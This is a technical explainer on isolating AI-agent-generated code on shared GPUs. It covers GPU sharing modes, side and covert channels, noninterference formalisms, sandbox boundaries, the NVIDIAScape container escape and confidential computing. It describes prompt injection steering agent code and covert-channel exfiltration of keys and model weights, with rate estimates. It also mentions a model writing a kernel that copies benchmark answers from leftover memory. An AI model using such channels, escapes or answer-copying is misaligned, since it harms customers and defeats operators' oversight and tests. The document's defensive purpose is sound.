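# Isolating untrusted AI agent code on shared accelerators

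## How agent code comes to share an accelerator

An accelerator is a chip built for parallel arithmetic. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which runs most large language models. GPUs are expensive and many programs leave them partly idle, so operators often put several users' programs on the same device.

AI agents add a new sort of program to shared accelerators. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with outside tools, and many agents write code and run it as they go, often before anyone has read it. Some of that code runs on a GPU that also holds another customer's data or a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), so the operator has to keep the code separate from both. Whether operators can guarantee that separation, by making programs take turns on the hardware and controlling where information may flow, or can only make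 leaks harder is still an open question.

### One tool call, start to finish

A tool call is a step in which a model sends work to outside software and receives the result. Suppose a user asks Claude, Anthropic's model, for the standard deviation of ten numbers. Anthropic's developer guide, *Code execution tool*, describes the steps. The developer's request lists the tool as available. If Claude judges that running code would help, it writes a shell command or a program file as part of its output. Anthropic's servers run the command in a container, which gives a program its own view of files and processes on a machine it may share with other programs. The servers then send the program's output, any error messages and a return code (zero for success) back to the model, which continues its answer. All of this normally happens within one request, and the developer doesn't have to run any code.

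Each request gets a new container unless the developer asks for an earlier one. A reused container keeps its files and, in newer versions of the tool, its Python variables. Because one tool call can leave material behind for the next, the whole session needs to be isolated. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents, recommends a new sandbox (a restricted environment for untrusted code) for every session, because a sandbox kept from one user to the next can contaminate the second user's work.

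While the tool runs, the GPU that serves the model has nothing to compute for this agent, but it may well keep storing the agent's KV cache, the intermediate results that let the model continue a text without recomputing its beginning. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how keeping the cache saves work when the agent returns but occupies GPU memory in the meantime. A processed form of the user's prompt can therefore be in GPU memory while the generated code is running. How much that matters depends on where the code runs.

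### Three places the code can run

The simplest arrangement is to run agent code only on CPUs. Anthropic's container has one CPU, 5 GiB of memory and no internet connection, and the published list of its resources includes no GPU. *TAO* (2026), a scheduler for agent sessions, also assumes that tools run outside the inference service and that their CPU and memory do not count against the GPU budget. Modal, which rents out sandboxes, describes most coding-agent work as CPU-based. This is a vendor's description, but it is consistent with the other two examples. Code run this way still needs confinement, but it has no GPU it could use to observe other users.

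Some agent code needs a GPU, for instance to train a small model or test a GPU program, and it may get one that other people's jobs also use. Modal, for example, offers GPU support inside its sandboxes. *Metal Sandbox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for agents that write GPU programs on Apple computers, with up to four sessions on each machine. Each session has its own files, and the operating system blocks writes to other sessions' files. Only a queue separates the sessions' use of the GPU. Commands that use the GPU are supposed to run one at a time, mainly so that one agent's work does not disturb another's speed measurements, and an administrator lists which commands must wait. The system does not detect GPU calls, so a build command wrongly listed as harmless could use the GPU during another session's turn. This design is reasonable for a single laboratory's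 experiments but inadequate for strangers sharing a machine.

In the third placement, the code runs on the GPU that serves the model. This can happen because the machine has only one GPU. *AgentServe* (2026), for example, serves agents from a single consumer GPU, and any tool on such a machine that needs a GPU has to use the same one. Generated code can also be put there deliberately, as part of the serving software. This software spends most of its time in GPU kernels, functions that the CPU launches and the GPU executes, and language models can now write these. *FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) swaps generated GPU kernels into two serving engines, SGLang and vLLM, without changing the engines' code. It validates each GPU kernel by comparing its output with a reference and measuring its speed. A GPU kernel could pass both tests and still read memory it shouldn't, and here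 that memory belongs to the engine and holds the model's weights and many users' KV caches.

### The parts of a GPU

*Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, describes how a typical program for NVIDIA GPUs runs. The program, running on the CPU, reserves memory on the GPU, copies its data there, launches one or more GPU kernels, copies the results back and releases the memory. These steps use nearly every part in the table below, and other programs also use most of those parts. The cache and memory sizes are for the version of NVIDIA's H100 that Gu and colleagues tested.

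| Part | What it does | What uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming multiprocessor (SM) | Executes threads in groups of 32; an H100 has up to 132 SMs, depending on the version | The threads placed on it |
| Registers | Hold the values a thread is working on | One thread at a time |
| Scratch memory ("shared memory" in NVIDIA's terms) | A small, fast store that the program manages itself | Threads on one SM |
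| L1 cache | Keeps copies of recently used data close to the SM | Threads on one SM |
| L2 cache | A larger, slower cache in front of device memory; 50 MB | All SMs |
| Address-translation cache | Keeps recent translations from a program's addresses to physical locations | Some levels serve a few SMs, others the whole GPU |
| Device memory | Holds data, weights and KV caches; 80 GB | The whole GPU |
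| Copy engines and link to the host (PCIe) | Move data between the computer's main memory and the GPU | Every program on the GPU |
| Driver | Software on the host that sets up the GPU's work | Every program that uses the GPU |

Every program on a GPU runs in a context, which separates it from other programs. Gu and colleagues compare the context to a process on a CPU. Kim, Lim and colleagues, in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, define it as an address space that a program's GPU kernels normally share. In the third placement, a generated GPU kernel runs inside a serving engine and is therefore already within the engine's context, so the boundary between contexts does nothing to restrain it.

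In a sandbox, agent code's requests to the accelerator still go through the driver. For example, gVisor, a widely used sandbox, forwards a program's GPU requests to NVIDIA's driver on the host.

### Four ways to share one GPU

By default, contexts on an NVIDIA GPU take turns running. Kim and colleagues explain that the driver keeps a list of waiting work and a hardware scheduler cycles through it, giving each context a time slice during which it has the whole GPU to itself. Data centres that manage containers with Kubernetes can present one GPU as several "replicas" and give these to different users. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* states that replicas have no memory or fault isolation from one another, and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* adds that they have no compute isolation either. Contexts still have separate address spaces, but no user has a fixed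 share of the memory or protection from a neighbour's crash.

Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on a GPU at the same time. They become clients of one server process and share its context, so a program that needs only part of the GPU leaves the rest for others. According to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, each client gets an isolated address space but only limited error containment. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), who set out to fix this weakness, report that a fault in one process can terminate every process running alongside it. NVIDIA also tells administrators to check that isolation between Linux users "can be safely disregarded" before putting several of them on one server, a condition that untrusted agent code does not meet.

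Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware of recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs into as many as seven instances. Each instance has its own SMs and its own path through the memory system, including part of the L2 cache and separate memory controllers. The instances still share the PCIe link, and Gu and colleagues measured a timing leak between instances even in the L2 cache, which MIG does partition.

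The last option is to give each user a whole device. Lee and colleagues surveyed language model providers and found that their offerings range from dedicated GPUs, sold by companies such as Together AI and Nebius, to discounted tiers on shared capacity. A dedicated GPU prevents other users from running code on the device at the same time, but the previous tenant's data may remain there unless the provider clears it.

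Sharing a GPU makes sense because agents leave it idle for most of their working time. Wang and colleagues recorded one coding session that lasted 31.6 minutes and used the GPU for only 44 seconds (2.32%). From sixteen recorded sessions, they estimate that a machine with four agents completes 2.14 times as much work as a machine with one, provided that new sessions always replace finished ones and the average durations hold. The gain is less than fourfold because the agents slow each other down. An average session took 45.1 minutes, including 21.0 minutes of waiting for tools.

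Small models waste GPUs in the same way. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* describes speech models that each occupy an entire GPU but use a fraction of its memory. In NVIDIA's benchmark of a voice application, MIG handled about 1.00 request per second per GPU and time slicing about 0.76. MIG also provides stronger isolation, which suggests that separating workloads does not always reduce throughput, although the benchmark covers only one workload and was run by the company that sells the hardware.

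### How a shared machine leaks

Two households that share a washing machine can learn about each other from it. The dial stays on the programme that the last household chose, and anyone can read it. This is a storage channel, a leak through a stored value. How long the machine is busy also reveals information, since three long washes in a row suggest that the neighbours have guests. This is a timing channel, a leak through how long something takes. Both are side channels because the neighbours don't mean to reveal anything.

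Now suppose the house rules forbid the households to communicate, but a member of one wants to send a message to a friend in the other. They agree that a long wash means 1 and a short wash means 0. The friend still learns by waiting for the same machine, but the sender is now cooperating, which makes the route a covert channel.

Programs that share a GPU can leak information through leftover data and through timing. One program may be able to read data that another left in memory or registers. A program also reads data faster from a cache than from device memory, so it can tell when another program's activity has pushed its data out of the cache. Time slices leak information too. Kim and colleagues identified the model a neighbour was training from the length of its time slices.

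Covert channels are the worst case for isolation, because a cooperating sender can pick the strongest signal available and repeat it until the receiver reads it correctly. They are also a practical risk for agent code. A malicious program in a container with no internet connection could pass a customer's file bit by bit to a cooperating program that shares the same GPU and runs in a container with internet access.

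### Why the code counts as hostile

An accomplice is plausible even when a customer's own assistant writes the code, because neither the customer nor the model's developer controls everything that shapes that code.

An attacker can influence an agent's code through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads while working. The model may follow them as though the user had given them, in which case the attacker is in effect writing the code. Attackers can also use software packages, since generated programs often import libraries and an attacker can publish a harmful one under a plausible name. Anthropic's container prevents this by allowing only libraries installed in advance, but a sandbox that lets agents download packages has no such protection.

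Some generated code is wrong. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) argues for strict isolation because models can produce arbitrary and possibly unsafe code even without an attacker. Xing and colleagues run a public leaderboard for generated GPU kernels. At the time of their paper, the most accurate model, an August 2025 version of GPT-5, passed the correctness tests 83.9% of the time. Most of the errors were failures to compile, which endanger nobody. The other faulty programs run but do the wrong thing, and on a GPU shared through MPS, one bad memory access can end everybody's work.

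Agents may also exceed their instructions. Xing and colleagues designed against the possibility that a model under pressure to score well might write a GPU kernel that finds the reference answers in leftover memory and copies them. Such a kernel would do what an attacker's code does, even though nobody intended an attack. To prevent this, their strictest test mode gives each submission its own process and destroys the GPU context afterwards. The default mode keeps a long-lived process for each GPU because starting a new one every time is slow. An operator must plan for all these cases, so working out which one applies helps little. It is safer to presume that any generated code will read or send whatever the hardware allows.

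What agent code could learn depends on what else the device holds. Other users' inputs and results pass through device memory, registers and scratch memory. A GPU that serves a model also holds prompts and KV caches, and an observer can learn something about them without reading them. Gu and colleagues inferred the number of tokens (word fragments) going into and out of a model from timing alone, and token counts can hint at the topic. Model weights are often the most valuable item, since anyone who copies them has the model. Cryptographic keys are the smallest, at a few dozen to a few thousand bits, so a channel far too slow to copy a model's weights can leak a key in minutes. Kim and colleagues cite several earlier attacks that recovered keys from programs on a shared GPU.

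## Stating what must not leak

Nobody can prove or refute a claim that agent code is "isolated" unless the claim specifies which information must stay secret and from whom. For example, NVIDIA describes MPS clients as having isolated address spaces, which addresses reading memory but not leaks through timing. Computer scientists have worked on more precise claims since the 1970s, and much of that work applies to accelerators with little change.

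### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives data to a service, a program that belongs to someone else. Even if the operating system stops the service from reading anything except that data, the service can still pass the data to its owner. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak usually leaves the customer no evidence. Preventing such leaks is the confinement problem. A tool call has the same structure: the user's session is the customer, the generated program is the service, and anyone who influenced the code takes the place of the owner.

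Lampson wanted to confine "an arbitrary program". Under his standard, a confined program may fail, and the system may stop it for trying to escape, but no program may leak information. This standard suits generated code, which the operator has to presume hostile.

A service can leak data in many ways. In Lampson's examples, it writes a file for its owner to collect, or encodes data in the bill it sends. It can open and close a file so that another program reads one bit at a time by checking whether the file is locked. It can also vary how heavily it uses the disk, so that the other program notices the machine slowing down. This last signal is noisy, but a suitable encoding gets the message through however small the effect, as long as it isn't zero. An operator therefore can't dismiss a timing channel just because its signal is weak.

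The simplest solution is to forbid a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson thought this impractical, because programs need the operating system even to share the processor. He proposed that the customer decide in advance what each channel will show, such as the size of the bill or the load on the machine. A trusted operating system then holds the program to those values, slowing it down if necessary. Padding applies the same idea by stretching an operation to a fixed duration so that its length reveals nothing. Where enforcement is too burdensome, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

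Lampson's method depends on a complete list of channels, and he doubted that anyone could rigorously compile one for even a moderately complex system.

### Comparing two runs

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines noninterference in terms of what an observer sees. One group of users does not interfere with a second if deleting the first group's commands from any sequence of commands by all users leaves the outputs that the second group receives exactly the same. Testing for noninterference requires no list of channels such as files, bills and locks, because a leak through any of them would change those outputs.

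Later authors usually compare two runs that differ in a secret. The definition that Sabelfeld and Myers give in *A Model for Delimited Information Release* comes to this, in slightly simpler notation:

For all M₁, M₂: if M₁ ~ M₂, then Out(c, M₁) = Out(c, M₂).

Here c is the program, and M₁ and M₂ are two possible initial memories. M₁ ~ M₂ means that they agree on everything the observer is allowed to see, so they can differ only in the secret. Out(c, M) is what the observer can see when a run of c from M ends. If the formula holds, the observer can't tell which secret was in memory.

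It does not yet cover time. Consider a program that reads a secret bit, does a million extra multiplications if the bit is 1, and then prints "done". Both runs print the same word, so the program satisfies the formula, yet anyone with a clock can read the bit. The timing-sensitive form replaces Out with Obs, a list of outputs and the moments at which they arrive:

Obs(c, M) = (o₁, t₁), (o₂, t₂), …

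For all M₁, M₂: if M₁ ~ M₂, then Obs(c, M₁) = Obs(c, M₂).

Each o is an output, and each t is the time of that output. The program that prints "done" violates this version because t₁ depends on the secret bit.

A neighbour on a shared GPU may receive no output from the program that holds the secret. Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019), in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, point out that an observer can instead time its own progress through a shared cache. To cover this case, c must stand for the whole machine running both programs, and its outputs must include the neighbour's clock readings. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, accordingly include the exact wall-clock time in what a running program can observe.

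Run times on real hardware vary even when no secret changes, so the equals sign needs interpretation. Heiser and colleagues treat the duration of each step as a fixed but unspecified function of the hardware's state. If two runs leave the observer with the same state, its next step takes the same time in both, and a proof doesn't have to specify that time. Someone measuring a real machine would compare the distributions of times over many runs.

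Hostile code can also leak secrets through runs that never finish. Sabelfeld and Myers's definition compares two runs only if both end, so a program that loops forever when the secret bit is 1 satisfies it. In *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, Bay and Askarov (2020) explain that definitions with this gap allow unlimited leakage, because malicious code can encode a secret in the number of outputs it produces before getting stuck. They say researchers generally agree that such definitions are adequate for trusted code, where the aim is to catch accidents, but that untrusted code needs a definition that covers progress or timing. The timed formula closes the gap if it also applies to unfinished runs, since an output missing from one run makes the two lists differ.

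### Letting the result out

Strict noninterference would make most tool calls useless. Suppose a company lets an agent run code on a payroll file inside a sandbox and wants the agent to receive only the average salary. The average depends on the salaries, so two runs with different payrolls can produce different outputs, which violates noninterference. The finishing time can also depend on the file, and the agent has to learn when the result is ready. To satisfy noninterference, every call would have to return the same answer at the same time regardless of the file's contents.

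Permitted release, which the literature calls declassification, repairs this by adding a condition. Sabelfeld and Myers's version, with times included, becomes:

For all M₁, M₂: if M₁ ~ M₂ and r(M₁) = r(M₂), then Obs(c, M₁) = Obs(c, M₂).

The new symbol r stands for the information that the policy lets out, calculated from the initial contents of memory. In the example, r is the average salary, so the agent may be able to tell two payrolls apart only if their averages differ.

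Sabelfeld and Myers illustrate this condition with a dishonest program that overwrites every salary with that of one employee and then releases the "average", which is now that person's pay. If two employees earn 2 and 3 in one run and 3 and 2 in the other, the true average is 2.5 both times, so the outputs must match. The dishonest program violates the condition because it returns 2 in one run and 3 in the other.

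In their small programming language, the statements that release information are part of the program. That won't do for agent code, because an attacker who can write the program can also write its release statements, so the policy has to come from outside the sandbox. Bay and Askarov offer one way to do this, in which a program can release information only if it holds an "authority" value that it cannot create itself. In their example, a host gives a third-party news widget a weakened authority, which lets the widget reveal that it has finished but not release the contents of any variable. Revealing that the program has finished is then a declared release like any other.

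A policy that is safe for one call may be unsafe for a whole session. Sabelfeld and Myers describe an electronic wallet that reveals only whether it holds enough money for a purchase. By choosing the prices carefully, an attacker can find a 20-bit balance in 20 queries. Their condition rules this out within a single program, but an agent could spread the queries over 20 tool calls, each of which satisfies the policy. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly excluded what people can infer by combining authorised information, so an operator has to address such inferences separately, for instance by limiting the number of calls.

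Many tool calls return free text, in which case r is the whole output. This policy does not protect the data from the session that receives the text, which is acceptable when the session owns the data. The policy can still forbid any release to a neighbour on the same GPU, so a release needs a named recipient. It may also need a prescribed path, such as from the sandbox to a checking program and then to the network, with no direct route between the sandbox and the network. Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992) provides a form of noninterference for such policies.

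Even when an output is harmless, its timing can leak a secret. Heiser and colleagues describe an encryption program that may publish its encrypted text but whose speed depends on the secret. The time of a single event can in principle encode an unlimited amount of information, as Zhang, Askarov and Myers note in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*. Releasing results only at set times limits that amount. If a sandbox stops every call after 60 seconds and returns results only on whole seconds, the finishing time has 60 possible values and carries at most log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits. Sending a 256-bit key through finishing times alone would take at least 44 calls. If every result waited for the full minute, the finishing time would leak nothing, but a one-second calculation would take 60 times as long. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov,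 Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a general class of such delays that can meet any chosen limit on leakage but reduce performance.

### Assuming a cooperating sender

An isolation claim should hold even if the program with the secret is trying to send it. If a program can't leak the secret deliberately, an innocent program can't leak it by accident, but preventing accidental leaks proves little about deliberate ones. Buckley and colleagues assume a deliberate sender because they consider it infeasible to rule out every program that might act as one. Bugs can turn harmless software into a sender, and the Spectre attacks of 2018 built one from fragments of innocent code.

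The formula can express this assumption without a new symbol. If the secret in M includes the generated program's code, then "for all M₁, M₂" covers every program the agent might run as well as every value it might hold. The neighbour must then observe the same things whether the sandbox contains a spreadsheet calculation or software designed to send signals.

Heiser and colleagues set aside covert channels between virtual machines that run at the same time on different cores in a public cloud, because a malicious program there could send the data over the network instead. That argument holds only for a sandbox with internet access.

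They also expected the links between processor cores to be safe from side channels because traffic on these links reveals no memory addresses, although a cooperating sender could easily use them to leak data. This may not hold for GPUs. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) cites later work that inferred communication patterns between GPUs from congestion on the links connecting them. A claim that already covers cooperating senders does not depend on predicting which links are safe from side channels.

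### How much a slow channel can carry

Where hardware can't prevent leakage entirely, the claim can limit it, as Lampson suggested. The standard measure is channel capacity, the highest rate at which a sender can transmit data with as few errors as desired. For a channel that sends R bits per second and flips each one independently with probability p, the capacity is

C = R(1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

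H(p) is the fraction of each bit that the sender loses to correcting errors. With no errors, H is 0 and the capacity equals R. If half the bits arrive flipped, H is 1 and the capacity is 0.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues built a covert channel between two MIG instances that sent 8,500 bits per second with an error rate of 1.5%. For an error rate p of 0.015, the binary entropy H is about 0.112, so the capacity C is 8,500 × 0.888, or about 7,500 bits per second. Sending two signals in parallel raised the rate to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5%, which gives a capacity of about 11,000 bits per second. The raw rate rose by 82% but the capacity by only 47%, because more of the traffic is needed to correct errors.

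| Secret | Size | Time at about 7,500 bits per second | Time at about 11,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic key | 256 bits | 0.03 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| File | 1 GB | 12 days | 8 days |
| Weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each | 35 GB | 14 months | 10 months |
| The same weights at 16 bits each | 140 GB | 4.7 years | 3.2 years |

The times assume that the sender can already read the secret, since a covert channel only carries data across a boundary. Agent code in an ordinary sandbox has no access to a model's weights, so the last two rows mainly concern code such as a generated GPU kernel running inside a serving engine. But an attacker with ten pairs of programs on ten GPUs could send a tenth of the weights through each pair and finish in under six months, even without compression.

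The capacities are also approximate. Nazaraliyev and colleagues counted missing and extra bits as errors along with flipped ones, but the formula assumes that no bits are lost or added. More importantly, an experiment measures one method of sending, and a better method might be faster. The result therefore shows that the hardware leaks at least about this much under those conditions. An operator who promises a maximum needs an argument that covers every possible method of sending.

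A limit on the leak rate is also hard to evaluate without specifying the secret and how long it stays valuable. At one bit per second, copying the 140 GB of weights would take more than 35,000 years, but a 256-bit key would leak in less than five minutes. Replacing the key every minute would limit the leak to 60 of each key's 256 bits. For small secrets, a useful limit therefore caps the total leaked during the secret's lifetime.

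### A specimen claim

Goguen and Meseguer separated the policy, a statement of what must not happen, from the system that is supposed to satisfy it. Writing the policy requires deciding what the users need, which can't be settled by mathematics. The policy must also come with assumptions about the hardware. Heiser and colleagues assume that the hardware can partition or reset its internal state, that these mechanisms work correctly, and that they cover all the state that affects execution time. Buckley and colleagues further restrict their proof to one processor core running one thread at a time and exclude leaks through heat, power use, sound and electromagnetic emissions.

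In the example below, two customers, A and B, take turns on one GPU. A's agent runs generated code on it, and B may be working with whoever influenced that code.

| Part of the claim | Specimen wording |
|---|---|
| Secrets | A's files, prompts, KV cache and keys, and the code that A's agent runs |
| Observer | B, including every program that B runs on the GPU before, between or after A's turns |
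| Permitted outputs | To A's session, the full result of each tool call. To the operator, the finishing time rounded up to a whole second, with a limit of 60 seconds. To B, nothing |
| Channels covered | Stored values and timing in the registers, scratch memory, caches, address-translation caches, device memory, copy engines, PCIe link and driver. Heat, power use, sound and electromagnetic emissions are outside the claim |
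| Hardware assumed | A named GPU model and driver version. Only one customer's work is on the GPU at a time, in turns whose schedule does not depend on A. Between turns, a reset returns all state that B could read or that could affect B's timing to fixed values, within a known maximum time, and B's turn starts only after that time has passed |
| Guarantee | For any two runs that differ only in A's secrets, B's programs receive the same values at the same times |

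If B's readings differed between two runs by more than the noise seen in repeated measurements, the guarantee would be false. If they differed because the reset missed a cache, the hardware assumption would also be false, and the operator would know what to repair. On a GPU without a complete reset, the operator could replace the last row with a limit, such as "B learns at most 40 bits about any one key before A replaces it", but would have to justify the number 40.

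## Confining the code and its access to the driver

The specimen claim covers what customer B can learn through the GPU and its driver. It offers little protection if customer A's agent code can send A's files over the internet, or take over the host machine and read everyone's files, because code that can do either doesn't need to signal through a cache. The operator therefore needs a software boundary around each tool call for the hardware protections to be useful.

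*Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a sandbox with no network access by default, no credentials for the surrounding system, a user account without administrator rights, a system disk that the program can't change, and limits on processor time and memory. A GPU makes the sandbox harder to secure because the sandbox must allow access to the driver, which runs with high privileges.

### How a request reaches the GPU

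*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) traces this path on an NVIDIA GPU. A program calls a library such as NVIDIA's CUDA, which runs inside the program and turns each call into commands for the GPU. Before any command can run, the driver creates a context, reserves device memory and writes the page tables, which map the program's addresses to physical locations in that memory. The driver also sets up a command buffer that the program can write to directly. From then on, the library puts commands into the buffer and updates a register on the GPU. The GPU's command processor fetches the commands and passes them to the SMs or the copy engines.

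Programs make setup requests through system calls to the operating system, so a sandbox can inspect or refuse them. But a program can launch a GPU kernel without a system call, and a sandbox that monitors only system calls doesn't detect that launch. Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2020) point out in *Telekine* that a program that has reserved all its GPU memory in advance can do everything else by writing to the command queue.

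A flaw in the driver can break the separation between GPU contexts as well as the separation between the sandbox and the host. The driver writes the page tables for every context, so an attacker who controls it can map another user's device memory into their own context.

### A container, gVisor or a virtual machine

A program in an ordinary container still uses the host's operating-system kernel, and NVIDIA's driver runs as part of that kernel. One exploitable flaw anywhere in the kernel is enough to let the program escape.

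gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the agent's code and the host. It answers the code's system calls itself, and a filter restricts the calls that it can make to the host in turn. Many flaws in Linux are then out of reach because the agent's code never touches the faulty part. GPU requests are the exception. A component called nvproxy copies each request's parameters into gVisor's memory, translates pointers where necessary and passes the request to NVIDIA's driver on the host. According to gVisor's documentation, nvproxy does not reproduce the driver's logic, check the memory buffers used for transfers or add any hardware isolation to what the driver provides.

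nvproxy does add a list of permitted requests, which gVisor's developers compiled by running many GPU programs. The agent's code can't reach a driver flaw in a function outside the list. gVisor gives little protection against flaws in functions on the list, so operators have to install driver updates promptly. They may have to wait until gVisor supports an update, because NVIDIA can change the layout of requests between driver releases, and nvproxy works only with versions whose layout its developers have added.

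A virtual machine has its own operating system, called the guest, and GPU passthrough gives it the whole GPU. In *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, Yang, Sonji and Jog used VFIO, the part of Linux that gives a virtual machine direct access to a device. NVIDIA's driver then runs in the guest. Agent code that exploits the driver gains control of the guest but needs another flaw to reach the host.

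| Boundary | Route of a setup request | What must be correct to protect the host | What a driver flaw exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Program, CUDA library, host's NVIDIA driver, GPU | The host's kernel, including the driver; the software that sets up the container; GPU firmware | The host and every user of the GPU |
| gVisor with nvproxy | Program, CUDA library, gVisor, host's NVIDIA driver, GPU | gVisor and its filter; the parts of the host's kernel that gVisor still calls; the permitted driver functions; the software that sets up the container; GPU firmware | The same, if the flaw is in a permitted function |
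| Virtual machine with GPU passthrough | Program, CUDA library, guest's NVIDIA driver, GPU | The hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines); VFIO; the hardware that limits which main memory the GPU can access; GPU firmware | Everything in that virtual machine |

For hostile code, the virtual machine is the best of the three if it serves only one customer. If several customers' sandboxes share the guest, they also share its driver, and a flaw in it exposes them all to one another. An operator can also run gVisor inside the virtual machine, so that an attacker has to break through two barriers. The virtual machine is expensive, though, because passthrough gives it the whole GPU, which agents leave idle for most of a session.

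### What file and network rules can't reach

Sandbox products for agents mostly control files, network connections and system calls. NVIDIA's sandbox, OpenShell, has a switch that makes a GPU available and a separate policy file that holds the security rules. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime enables GPU passthrough for an agent* explains that the two "do not interact", so switching on the GPU relaxes none of the rules. NVIDIA calls the result "full security policy enforcement", which is accurate for the rules it lists. Those rules cover files, the network, system calls and user privileges, but not GPU memory or timing.

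Kubernetes has a similar project called Agent Sandbox. Its *gVisor Isolation* shows how to run any sandbox under gVisor by setting one configuration field, and recommends Kata Containers, which use virtual machines, when each sandbox needs its own kernel. This setting changes which software separates the code from the host, but it doesn't clear GPU memory or divide a cache.

These file and network rules don't control memory accesses on the GPU. The operating system checks them when a program tries to open a file or send data, and a running GPU kernel does neither. The kernel reads and writes device memory through the GPU's own address translation, and the operating system on the CPU doesn't see the individual accesses. If A's program has copied a payroll file into device memory, a rule that forbids B to open the file on disk doesn't protect the copy. Only the GPU's page tables, and the clearing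 of memory after A has finished, keep B from reading it.

### An escape through GPU container software

The software that connects a container to a GPU can fail before the agent's code starts. NVIDIA Container Toolkit prepares containers to use the host's driver, and many cloud services depend on it. In May 2025, the security company Wiz reported a flaw in the toolkit to NVIDIA through the hacking contest Pwn2Own. On 15 July, NVIDIA published a fix for the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, which it rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity.

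Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces the flaw to a hook, one of the small helper programs that the toolkit runs on the host with high privileges while setting up a container. The hook inherited environment variables (settings that influence how a program starts) from the container image (the files a container is built from). Whoever made the image could use those settings to make the hook load code of their choice, and that code then controlled the host. The attack involved no malicious GPU kernel. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the public record of the flaw, classifies it as an untrusted search path, meaning that a program looks for its components in a place an attacker controls.

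NVIDIA's bulletin, which CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces, lists toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 as affected and 1.17.8 as the corrected version. The corrected version of GPU Operator, the related software for Kubernetes, is 25.3.1. Anyone who can't update can disable the hook instead. According to its *Release Notes*, NVIDIA added the hook in version 1.17.5 to restore a compatibility feature that the previous version had removed by default.

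The attacker needed control of the container image. Generated code running in an image built by the operator could not have exploited this flaw on its own, but an agent allowed to build images or choose them from a public collection could have. If the toolkit had run inside a virtual machine dedicated to one customer, the attacker would have gained control of only that machine. Wiz, which had disclosed another escape through the same toolkit in 2024, advises operators not to rely on containers alone and to add at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation. Such a barrier also helps against attacks that start elsewhere, such as memory corruption on the GPU that spreads to the host.

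### Protection from the host

A virtual machine protects the host from the agent's code, but the provider's administrators, or an intruder who has escaped from someone else's container onto the host, can still read the virtual machine's memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this.

In *Graviton*, Volos and colleagues proposed a GPU design to protect a customer's data and commands from an attacker who controls all the software on the host, including the driver, and can tap the connection between CPU and GPU. The design removes the driver's direct control over the page tables. The driver can still request memory, but the GPU's command processor handles these requests, records which context owns each piece of memory and rejects any mapping that would give an outsider access. It also clears the memory when the context ends. The customer's program encrypts its data and commands before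 they leave the protected part of the CPU, and only the GPU can decrypt them. The design needs no changes to the GPU's cores or memory controller. In tests on existing NVIDIA GPUs with the new hardware functions emulated, it added 17–33% to running times, mostly because of encryption.

NVIDIA's H100 was the first commercial GPU with such a mode, according to Yang and colleagues. It works with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts with keys that the hypervisor never holds. Unlike with *Graviton*, the customer has to trust the driver, but the driver runs inside the confidential machine, where the host can't alter it. When a program copies data to the GPU, the driver encrypts the data on the CPU and places it in a buffer that the host can read. The GPU fetches the data, decrypts it and stores it in device memory. On the newer Blackwell GPUs, the hardware can also encrypt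 traffic between GPUs.

Sources disagree about whether data is encrypted in device memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that it is. Yang and colleagues state that it is not, and Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, explain that access controls protect the memory instead. The second account is more likely to be correct, because it comes from two studies that examine the architecture, whereas Asad and Grunseid measured speed and explicitly took the security for granted. Encrypted data would remain unreadable if an access check failed, but the unencrypted data on an H100 or a B300 depends on that check for protection. NVIDIA's design relies on the memory chips being inside the GPU's package, where they would be very hard for an attacker to tap.

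#### What attestation proves

Before sending any secrets, the customer can ask for an attestation, a report that the hardware signs with a key traceable to its manufacturer. Asad and Grunseid describe two reports, one from the CPU about the virtual machine and one from the GPU. Together they show that the hardware is genuine, that confidential mode is on, and which software the machine loaded at launch. The GPU releases its encryption keys only after these checks succeed.

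An attestation identifies software but does not show that it is correct, so a driver with a known flaw can still have a valid report. The report also describes the machine at launch, before the agent writes its code, so it can identify the sandbox but not the program that will run in it. Attestation has a further gap on systems with several connected GPUs. Yin and Wang found that a customer on NVIDIA's B300 could not verify the host software that manages the links between GPUs, or the routes it had programmed.

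A customer who accepts these reports no longer has to trust the provider's administrators, the host's operating system or the hypervisor with the contents of the data, but still has to trust the CPU and GPU, their firmware and the driver. Agent code that runs inside the confidential machine is inside the protected boundary with the customer's data. If a model server and a generated program share the machine, encryption against the host does not keep the program away from the server's KV caches.

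### The price of confidential mode

Measurements on three recent NVIDIA GPUs show that confidential mode adds almost no overhead to computation on the GPU but can add a lot to communication with it.

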